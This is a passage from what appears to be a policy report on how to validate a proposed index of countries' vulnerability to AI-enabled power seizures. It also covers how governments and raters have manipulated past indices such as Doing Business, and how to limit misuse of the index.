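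Rufat and colleagues write that a test can fail because the scores measure vulnerability poorly, the outcomes measure harm poorly, or the theory connecting them is wrong. With a power-seizure index, people would argue about all three.

### Reading the indicators and comparing the scores

The easiest substitute for a real test is to ask experts whether the indicators cover the concept. The builders could go through each scenario in Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups step by step and ask which indicator would get worse at each step. If no indicator would, the index has a gap there. This check needs no data, and it would have shown that the CORDA pilot lacked an executive component, a gap its team noticed themselves. But experts who agree that an indicator belongs in the index may still be wrong about how much it matters, and the check will miss any route to power that nobody has thought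 of.

Another check is whether the index agrees with existing measures. Agreement proves little, because two indices that draw on the same data and assumptions will agree even if both are mistaken. Haider and colleagues found that the two pandemic scores correlated at 0.82 with each other, although neither predicted deaths.

The builders should expect the score for executive takeovers to correlate moderately with V-Dem's liberal democracy index. If the correlation were 0.95, the AI indicators would add almost nothing and the new index would be redundant. A correlation near zero would also be worrying, because courts and elections do offer some protection. The builders should expect a lower correlation for the company score, since the quality of a country's courts is weak evidence of who could overrule the head of an AI company.

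The benchmarks can conflict. Democracy Without Borders' *Democracy stabilizes globally after eight years of decline, EIU says* summarises the Economist Intelligence Unit's index for 2025, in which the world average rose slightly and almost three-quarters of countries improved or stayed the same. V-Dem's report on the same year, by Nord and colleagues, has a section headed "Democratic Gains Since 1978 Eradicated". They differ partly because the first describes one year's change and the second compares levels decades apart. But a new index could look right or wrong depending on which benchmark its builders picked, so they should use both.

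### Backtesting on past seizures

Builders can also calculate what the index would have shown before past attempts to seize power. Since it is meant to measure the chance that an attempt succeeds, the natural comparison is between successful and failed attempts. Powell and Thyne's list includes many of both.

One simple measure takes every possible pair of a successful and a failed attempt and counts how often the successful one happened in the country with the worse score. Suppose three successful coups happened in countries scoring 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and three failed ones in countries scoring 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3. Of the nine pairs, the index gets seven right:

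*7 / 9 ≈ 78%*

A random index would get 50% and a perfect one 100%. If a plain democracy score also got 78%, the new index would have added nothing.

There are several problems with this test:

- Plotters choose when to act, so hopeless attempts are rare and the data say little about the safest countries.
- There is no good list of failed executive takeovers. A leader who tries to pack a court and gives up may never appear in any dataset.
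- Experts often rate past years knowing what happened next. Someone who scores Hungary's institutions in 2009 today knows what Viktor Orbán did to them from 2010. Where possible, the builders should use the edition of V-Dem that was available at the time.
- AI did none of the work in these seizures, so the test covers only the political half of the index and could reward safeguards that AI may weaken.

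The maritime index by Bouka and Moulaye Ismail, which is meant to measure how exposed countries are to interruptions in shipping services, shows why it is useful to test an index on more than one kind of event. Countries that scored as more vulnerable before Covid-19 then lost more trade, with a correlation of −0.25 between score and trade. In the 2008–09 financial crisis, when demand collapsed, the correlation was +0.23. They take the contrast as evidence that the index is specific to shipping supply. This is a fair reading, but a correlation of −0.25 is weak and accounts for only about 6% of the variation in ranks.

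A similar prediction could apply to a power-seizure index. The score for military officers should predict coups well and executive takeovers badly, and the score for leaders in office should do the reverse. If both scores predicted both kinds of event equally well, they would probably be measuring general instability.

Builders can also check the index on a few famous cases. It should show some weakness in Venezuela before Hugo Chávez and real strength in South Korea before the failed martial law of 2024. This check finds errors like the LSE coup model's miss in the United States in 2021. But builders already know the famous cases and can adjust the indicators until the index gets every case right. It is better to set aside half of the cases before choosing any indicators and have someone else keep them.

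The index's AI indicators have to be tested on existing AI systems instead of actual seizures. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems across regimes and finds the same features enabling authoritarian control in democracies and dictatorships, including heavy reliance on automation, centralised data and gaps in oversight. These features don't require advanced AI. Coders could score the agencies behind such systems without knowing how the researchers had classified them. The index should treat an unaccountable police database as a vulnerability even if it is technically crude and the country is a democracy. If it doesn't, its AI indicators are probably tracking regime type or technical sophistication. This test would provide evidence about control and repression, and only indirectly about seizing power.

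### Testing one mechanism at a time

Many of the steps in an AI-enabled power seizure have already happened, or could happen under controlled conditions. The argument behind the index is roughly that AI does the work of soldiers and officials, so a plotter needs fewer people and the plot is more likely to succeed. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police hired fewer people after buying facial-recognition AI, which is evidence for an early step in this argument.

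Other links can be tested. An auditor could ask one administrator to try, with permission, to change a police system's instructions without anyone else noticing. If the agency had reported that three people must approve every change but the administrator succeeded alone, the indicator would be wrong for that agency. Testing 30 systems this way would show how far to trust official answers, and would probably cost less than collecting them for another year.

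It is harder to test whether AI makes illegal orders easier to carry out. Researchers could run simulations in which officials receive an order of doubtful legality, with some working in a large team and others supervising software that does most of the work. Volunteers in a simulation aren't risking their careers or lives, so the results would be suggestive at best.

Testing parts separately also protects against an index that works for the wrong reasons. In the Sandy study, the expert-weighted index did fairly well overall, but its five components had six significant relationships in the wrong direction and five in the right one. The main weakness of this approach is that each step of a seizure may work on its own while the whole plot fails. For example, AI might replace soldiers and might fool officers, but a plot could still collapse because the two systems came from suppliers who refused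 to cooperate.

Scenario exercises are one way to examine the whole chain. The Federation of American Scientists (2021) noted that in the hopeful scenario for democracy in *Global 2040*, a US intelligence forecasting exercise, leading Chinese and Russian scientists sought asylum in the West, which was at odds with US immigration policy. The exercise was useful because it exposed that mismatch, although nobody had shown that the scenario was likely.

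In a tabletop exercise, one team could play the plotters in a country with the safeguards its score assumes, and another could play the courts, army and press. If the plotters keep winning by a route that no indicator covers, the index needs another indicator. Their win rate is weak evidence of the real odds, since it depends on who plays and what the organisers assume AI can do.

### What forecasters expect

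Forecasts are the only substitute that is directly about the future. The largest relevant survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It regularly asks AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) about the effects of AI.

For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026 how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit will class as authoritarian in 2040. Two are now classed that way (China and Russia), and the median expert expects roughly the same number then. But if AI progress is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies turn authoritarian and a 5% chance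 that three or more do. Those who gave higher numbers thought AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

To see what this implies for one country, suppose each of the eight had the same chance and they were independent of one another. A 25% chance of two or more then corresponds to about 12% per country, because

*1 − 0.88⁸ − 8 × 0.12 × 0.88⁷ ≈ 0.25*

The same assumption gives a 6% chance of three or more, close to the experts' 5%. A 12% chance over 14 years is about 0.9% a year, nine times the rate guessed in the waiting calculation. But the two rates measure different things, because the survey covers any route to authoritarian rule, including those without AI. Germany and India surely don't face the same risk, either.

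The LEAP question also can't test an index, because its forecasts are for a total and not for each country. Forecasters would need to answer a question about vulnerability for every country in the index, such as "If the head of government illegally tried to stay in power before 2035, how likely is it that they would still be in power a year later?" The index's builders could then check whether countries with worse scores also get higher forecasts.

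The arithmetic mean ranks the four invented countries R, Q, P and S, from most to least vulnerable. If forecasters gave R 70%, P 60%, Q 50% and S 10%, their ranking would only swap P and Q, and the rank correlation would be 0.8. More usefully, the builders could ask the forecasters why they were so worried about P. If they said that good courts can't stop whoever controls the AI, that would be an argument against the arithmetic mean. The forecasters' agreement with the index would be evidence for it only if they had not seen the scores or helped to set the weights.

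Survey results need careful wording, because the share of people who expect an event is easy to confuse with its probability. In the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2034*, 11% of respondents expected Russia to become a failed state within ten years, 5% expected it of the United States, and one person expected it of China. If every respondent had put Russia's chance at 20%, the share expecting it would have been zero.

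An earlier LEAP question had a related problem. It asked what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and the report at first presented the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, showed that a person who believed the chance was 23% could sensibly answer about 35%. The institute corrected the text. It had a good reason to ask about the panel's votes, because it can count them in 2030 and score the forecasts. Country forecasts should ask both what people believe and about something that can be checked within a few years, such as whether a government will have ignored a ruling of its highest court.

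### Why agreement among experts is not truth

Averaging many forecasts improves accuracy a great deal when forecasters make different mistakes. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, researchers asked 208 academic experts to forecast the results of 15 versions of an experiment. The average forecast correlated at 0.77 with the results and did better than 96% of the individual experts.

Averaging can't remove a mistake that everyone shares. Suppose each expert's forecast is off by 20 points for reasons of their own and by another 10 because the whole field has the wrong idea. With 100 experts, the individual errors average out to about 2 points, but the shared error is still 10, so the panel's forecast would look more accurate than it is.

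In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about long-term risks. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked their answers to 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both had underestimated AI progress.

Something similar may be true of LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Six of these seven famous mathematics problems were then open, and OpenAI's agents solved one ten months later. The solution doesn't refute a 60% forecast, but it came early in a 15-year window.

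Murphy and colleagues also found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. An index that matched the average forecast would therefore disagree with many individual experts. Comparing an index with forecasts is useful mostly because a large disagreement shows where to look for an error in one or the other.

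### When robustness stands in for validation

Index builders who can't test their index against outcomes are tempted to offer robustness checks instead. One example is *The Sentience Readiness Index*, which scores 31 jurisdictions on their readiness for sentient AI, something no country has had to deal with. The United Kingdom ranks first with only 49 out of 100.

Tony Rost, who created the index, tested it in several ways. Giving all six categories equal weight produced a ranking that correlated at 0.995 with the original. Rost also compared the index with a general ranking of governments' readiness for AI, to check that it measures something different. The Netherlands ranks 7th for readiness and 19th on Rost's index. This shows that the index is distinct, but not that it is a good measure of vulnerability.

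The more revealing check tested the scores themselves, which language models assigned and advisers then reviewed. Rost repeated the scoring several times for 15 jurisdictions, and the Netherlands' total ranged from 30.4 to 50.3. Its published score is 32.35, but the highest repeated score would have put it above the United Kingdom. High correlations between alternative rankings are therefore weak evidence that the index is reliable, because every ranking starts from the same unreliable scores.

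Rost acknowledges these limits. No independent raters scored the countries blind, so we don't know how closely raters would agree. The CORDA team also ran sensitivity tests but no test against outcomes, which is reasonable for a pilot. But it would be misleading for a press release to call the ranking "validated" because it is stable under other weights.

### Writing down what would count as failure

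After Covid-19, defenders of the Global Health Security Index had good explanations for its poor early results, but because they gave them afterwards, nobody could tell them from excuses. Some of the problems, including the undercounting of deaths, were foreseeable in 2019. The builders of a power-seizure index should therefore publish, before they calculate any scores, which results would make them change or withdraw the index.

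The thresholds below are judgements, and other builders might set them differently:

| Result | What the builders would do |
|---|---|
| On the past attempts they set aside, the index does no better than a plain democracy score | Rebuild the political components, or use the democracy score |
| A score correlates above 0.9 with an existing democracy index | Stop publishing that score as a separate measure |
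| In more than a fifth of audited systems, one person can do what officially takes several | Replace self-reported answers with audits, or drop the indicator |
| Two independent teams place more than one country in ten in different bands | Rewrite the coding rules before publishing |
| In exercises, plotters repeatedly win by a route that no indicator covers | Add an indicator and rescore every country |
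| Independent forecasters and the index differ widely on a country, and the builders can't explain why | Publish both results and mark the score as disputed |

The index's designers should decide in advance what counts as a seizure or an attempt, who will judge whether an event qualifies, and when they will test the index. The Global Health Security Index would have failed a test in July 2020 and passed one a year later, so anyone free to choose the date could have gotten either result.

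Real events belong on the list too, because a few of them can refute an index even though they can't confirm it. Suppose the builders state that the safest fifth of countries carry only 5% of the total risk. If the first AI-enabled seizure happened in one of those countries, the odds against it would have been 19 to 1, which calls for a public review. If the second did as well, the chance of both would have been

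*0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025*

or 1 in 400, and the builders should withdraw the index. Failed attempts should count as well, if investigators conclude that an attempt in a supposedly safe country failed only by luck.

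## Political pressure and manipulation after publication

Governments often respond to a bad rating, but improving the rating can be easier than fixing the problems it measures. A power-seizure index would be especially prone to this kind of manipulation, because a leader who wants to keep the option of a takeover does not want to reduce the country's vulnerability.

### Why ratings move governments

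Some of the best evidence comes from ratings on human trafficking. Since 2001 the US State Department has published a yearly report that sorts countries into tiers, from Tier 1 (best) to Tier 3 (worst). In 2004 it added a watch list between Tiers 2 and 3. Fewer than 10% of states had criminalized trafficking when the monitoring began, and roughly 70% had done so about a decade later.

Kelley and Simmons (2015), in *Politics by Number*, tested whether the report contributed to this. They followed about 160 countries from 2000 to 2011 and estimated the chance that a country would pass such a law in a given year if it hadn't already. In simplified form, their model is

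*chance of a law this year = baseline chance × effect of the report × effects of other factors*

Countries in the report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to pass a law as countries outside it. If the baseline were 3% a year, that would mean about 11%, and over ten years about 70% of rated countries would act, compared with 26% of the others. The effect depended on the grade:

| Grade | Chance of a new law, compared with unrated countries |
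|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 2.6 to 3.4 times |
| Tier 2 | 1.7 to 1.9 times |
| Watch list | 4.6 to 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 | 7.2 to 8.2 times |

A country's first drop to the watch list or below roughly doubled its chance of passing a law by the third year. American aid by itself made little difference, and countries that received none still responded.

Kelley and Simmons found little sign that the State Department gave bad grades to countries that were about to act anyway. Countries with bad grades tended to have worse civil liberties, more corruption and weaker rule of law, all of which should make a new law less likely. Kelley and Simmons accept that their statistics can't prove causation.

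They describe three ways a rating can influence a government. It can give voters and campaigners at home something to demand. It can embarrass the officials responsible, or flatter them, as when Pakistan's interior ministry credited its minister with getting the country off the watch list. And it can affect a country's funding, because lenders and donors use ratings. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency, helps only countries that score above the median on indicators produced by others.

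The study measured whether countries had passed a law, though, and passing a law is much easier than enforcing it. Kelley and Simmons note that the tiers may miss governments that comply selectively.

### Doing Business

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. According to Verdict (2021), leaders including David Cameron, Narendra Modi and Vladimir Putin set national targets based on the ranking, and the Bank made some loans conditional on a country improving its rank.

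India rose from 142nd in the World Bank's Doing Business ranking when Modi took office in 2014 to 63rd in 2019. openDemocracy's *Inside India's battle to control the democracy narrative* describes how the government chose reforms to fit the scoring method, which covered only Delhi and Mumbai. For example, it dropped the requirement for new companies to have an official seal and moved export paperwork online. These changes were real but small, and didn't necessarily make business much easier elsewhere in India.

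The Bank's own managers also changed scores. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) give the fullest account in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*. The Bank hired their law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate, and they reviewed about 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees.

In October 2017 the Bank was negotiating with its member countries for more capital, and Chinese officials had complained repeatedly about their ranking. The finished draft put China 85th, down from 78th. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked what would happen if the team added Hong Kong's data to China's. This would have put China 70th, but Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected it for political reasons. The next idea was to count only the higher-scoring of Beijing and Shanghai, but the same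 rule would have raised other countries' scores too.

A few team leaders then looked for data points where there was some "reasonable question" about the right answer. They changed three data points, on starting a business, legal rights for borrowers and lenders, and paying taxes. China's score rose by nearly one point, and its rank returned to 78th.

The investigators found no proof that Kim ordered improper changes, and said their review did not imply misconduct by Chinese officials. They concluded that Georgieva had pressured the team. She said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role, according to niepelt.ch's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*.

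In the draft of the 2020 edition, Jordan led the list of most improved countries, and Saudi Arabia came second. Simeon Djankov, a senior manager, thought Jordan's place was not credible and sent an employee to check its data. The data were correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score until it passed Jordan. One of the changes to Saudi Arabia's data concerned value-added tax, and the team altered the United Arab Emirates' data to match because its tax system was similar. Djankov also had the team ignore three reforms in Azerbaijan, which lowered its score by nearly two points. He told the investigators that this decision was correct.

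Machen and colleagues attributed these changes partly to staff's fear of losing their jobs if they objected. Many of the team's rules were unwritten, so nobody could point to the one a manager was breaking. The Bank also sold advice to governments, including Saudi Arabia's, on improving the conditions it was scoring, so it had a financial interest in their success.

The World Bank (2021) announced the end of the report on 16 September, the day it released the investigation. Its replacement, Business Ready (B-READY), first appeared in October 2024 with 50 economies. It surveys companies as well as experts, scores how rules work in practice separately from the rules themselves, and publishes no overall ranking. A government can still abolish the company seal, but it gains less if companies report that registering takes as long as before.

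In the China case, the team could help China's score without inventing a number, by choosing among answers that experts disputed. A power-seizure index would have far more disputed questions, so its builders should log every change made to a score after the first draft, with the reason and the name of the person who approved it.

### India's response to its democracy ratings

In 2021 the American organisation Freedom House downgraded India from "free" to "partly free", and V-Dem classed it as an electoral autocracy, a state that holds elections but lacks other essentials of democracy. According to Article 14's *India’s Demotion to Electoral Autocracy Is Fair*, India's foreign ministry called Freedom House's judgements "as inaccurate and distorted as their maps".

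In private, officials took the ratings seriously because they could affect the government's borrowing costs. *Global Perception Indices* (2023), a paper by the prime minister's economic advisers, says that democracy ratings feed into the World Bank's governance indicators, which carry about 18–20% of the weight in a country's credit rating. A single democracy rating counts for much less, since the indicators combine many sources, but even a slightly worse credit rating can raise those costs.

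India's government had already begun tracking its scores. The Reporters' Collective's *Revealed* found that the government told 19 ministries to monitor more than 30 indices. In its briefing papers, the law ministry partly agreed with the critics, writing in one that India's investigating agencies "have become politicised". Officials also identified seven researchers in India who had contributed to the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index and named them in government files. The Economist Intelligence Unit declined Indian diplomats' offer of data, according to openDemocracy.

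The Indian government then asked the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank, to produce a democracy rating, according to an Al Jazeera report relayed in The Wire's *Govt Hires ORF to Make New Democracy Ratings Index*. The Reporters' Collective couldn't confirm this, and the foundation had published no rating by then. A different Indian body, the World Intellectual Foundation, launched a Responsible Nations Index in January 2026. It ranked India 16th of 154 countries, ahead of the United States and China, according to Business Today's *Ahead of the US, China, Japan, India ranks 16th* (2026).

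Some criticism of the ratings is fair. The sociologist Salvatore Babones told openDemocracy that nothing had really changed in India except that the experts were now depressed. The experts' mood may explain small changes in a score, but it is a weaker explanation here, given what the law ministry's own officials wrote.

Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's director, said that both Indian professors on its advisory board asked to leave because of harassment, and that one was more or less forced out of his university. The ratings are still politically useful in India. In September 2026 the opposition politician P. Chidambaram drew attention to India's latest V-Dem score, 0.38 for 2025. Outlook India's *India's V-Dem Score Hits Lowest Since 1975* (2026) reports that this ranked the country 106th of 179.

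### The United States and the money behind ratings

When V-Dem reported the steep decline in American democracy in March 2026, the White House reacted much as the Indian government had. A spokeswoman, Olivia Wales, called V-Dem an "irrelevant, blatantly biased organization", according to The Public's Radio's *Trump is dismantling democracy at unprecedented speed, global report finds*. Wike (2026), in *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy*, reports that several separate evaluations recorded a fall in 2025. This weakens the charge of bias, though organisations that consult similar experts could share a bias.

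A threat to funding may do more damage than insults. In 2025 the US government ended almost 70% of its awards for democracy and human rights work, more than 1,600 grants worth over $14 billion, according to the Global Democracy Coalition's *When Aid Fades* (2025). Most of that money paid for work other than ratings, such as election assistance and independent media, but researchers who rate countries rely on local journalists and campaigners for much of their information.

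Freedom House, which had depended heavily on US government grants, filed notices of 106 layoffs in April and May 2025, according to LayoffTracker's *Freedom House Inc layoffs in 2025*. Freedom House has also criticised the State Department for removing key sections from the department's human rights reports. A government scored by a power-seizure index could likewise cut the index's funding and withdraw free data that it uses.

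### What a government could fake

Indicators based on documents or a government's own declarations are the easiest to fake.

| Indicator | Cheap way to improve it | Evidence that is harder to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for government AI | Pass a law and never enforce it | Cases where a court or auditor used the law to stop a system |
| Number of AI suppliers | Sign token contracts | Spending by underlying model, from suppliers' records |
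| People who must approve a change | Add officials who sign whatever they get | Tests in which an auditor tries to bypass them |
| Parliament's access to AI systems | Grant a right without staff or time | Inspections completed, and what changed afterwards |
| Autonomous weapons in service | Call them "supervised" | Export records, satellite images and photographs from exercises |

Suppose a government buys 90% of its AI from one company and gives four others 2.5% each. It can truthfully declare five suppliers. The effective number, calculated as for armed forces, is

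*1 / (0.9² + 4 × 0.025²) ≈ 1.2*

and if all five use the same company's model, it is 1. The builders should never accept a plain count where they can get shares.

India's two cities suggest another way to manipulate the index. If coders examine only the police and the army, a leader can hide surveillance by moving it to the tax office. The builders should therefore start with what the state can do to people, such as tracking them or freezing their accounts, and then find out which agency does it.

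### Defences and their costs

The most obvious defence is to use data that doesn't pass through the government being scored, such as suppliers' accounts, court records and surveys of officials. This data is expensive to collect and scarcest in secretive countries, and suppliers may be unwilling to anger a large customer.

**Unannounced indicators** make it harder for governments to tailor reforms to the scoring method. The builders could publish most questions in advance and keep a few secret until the results come out. If a country improves by 20 points on the published questions and by 2 on the secret ones, its score has probably improved more than its safeguards. However, governments can't act on advice they haven't seen, and they may call the secret questions unfair.

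Secrecy also makes it easier for the publisher to cheat. Djankov made a change to one *Doing Business* indicator earlier than planned after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. The builders should deposit the sealed questions with an outside auditor before they collect any data, so that nobody can pick questions to hurt a particular country.

Publishing uncertainty ranges makes small manipulations less worthwhile. A score change of nearly one point moved China seven places, but the change would have meant little if China's published range had run from 70th to 90th. But wide ranges also weaken the pressure on governments. Kelley and Simmons found much stronger reactions to the watch list than to Tier 2, which suggests that governments respond to clear cutoffs, and wide ranges blur them.

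Independent funding is the hardest safeguard to arrange. A government can cancel its grants, and AI companies would be funding a score that covers their own executives. Foundations are safer, but Indian critics used V-Dem's support from George Soros's Open Society Foundations to discredit it. The builders could cap each funder at perhaps 20% of the budget and take no money from governments or AI companies. They would then spend more time raising money and could probably cover fewer countries.

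Machen and colleagues recommended further protections that cost less: written procedures, regular outside audits, keeping rankings within the team until they are final, and open data that researchers can check. The index's publisher should also refuse to sell advice to the governments it scores.

The builders need to protect their coders as well. V-Dem keeps its country experts anonymous, which Lindberg says Swedish and European law requires. Anonymity makes it harder for the public to judge the coders, but a coder who reports that one minister controls the police software could be in danger.

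### Could the index help a plotter?

A detailed score might show plotters where to strike. It could also encourage them, if Forethought is right that many of them would act only when they saw an easy chance.

The people best placed to seize power usually know the weak points already. A defence minister knows who can redirect the drones, while most members of parliament probably don't, so publishing that one person controls them informs parliament more than the minister. This argument is weaker for outsiders, who may not know the weak points, and for technical details. An index could therefore report that a country's software updates lack a second approval without naming the contractor or the server.

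Security researchers handle a similar problem by telling a software maker about a flaw privately and publishing it later, often after 90 days. The index's builders could do the same with a country's weaknesses, but the person responsible for fixing a weakness may be the one who benefits from it. They should therefore send the details to a legislative committee with opposition members or to an independent auditor, and not to the executive alone.

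### Could a leader use the label?

A president could point to a high vulnerability score for AI companies, declare an emergency and put allies in charge of the companies. This danger is realistic, since the US government has already used a security label against Anthropic after the company refused the government's terms.

Separate scores for each type of perpetrator would let critics show when a change that reduces one risk increases another. For example, if the president's allies take over a company, its vulnerability to its own executives might fall from 0.8 to 0.5 while the country's vulnerability to its leader rises from 0.3 to 0.7. Journalists could then report both numbers. In every edition, the builders should also list the remedies that would make a score worse, starting with appointing loyalists.

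None of this would stop a determined leader from quoting one number and ignoring the rest. But such a leader could find another pretext without the index, which would at least give opponents evidence to use against him.

### Private reports and profiles without ranks

The builders could avoid some of these problems by giving scores only to legislatures. That would keep sensitive details from plotters and make the scores less useful for propaganda, but it would also remove most of the public pressure, and a majority loyal to the leader could suppress the report. In India, officials twice blocked parliamentary questions about the country's democracy rating, in 2021 and 2022, even though the rating was public.

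Another option is to publish a profile of each country without ranking it. Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) is an example. For July to October 2026, it rated one aspect of American democracy as stable, five as under pressure and two as of serious concern. Readers can see which aspects are rated worst, and governments have no rank to lobby over. Governments would still lobby over the categories, particularly when they were close to a worse one.

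Dropping the ranks may not reduce the index's influence much, because the trafficking report was influential with tiers alone and never ranked countries from first to last. A power-seizure profile could draw similarly clear lines by attaching a public warning to a few conditions, such as one person being able to direct armed drones alone. The names of the systems and the details of their weaknesses could go to the legislature in a separate report. A public note could disclose that the report exists, so that a committee that ignored it would have to explain why.
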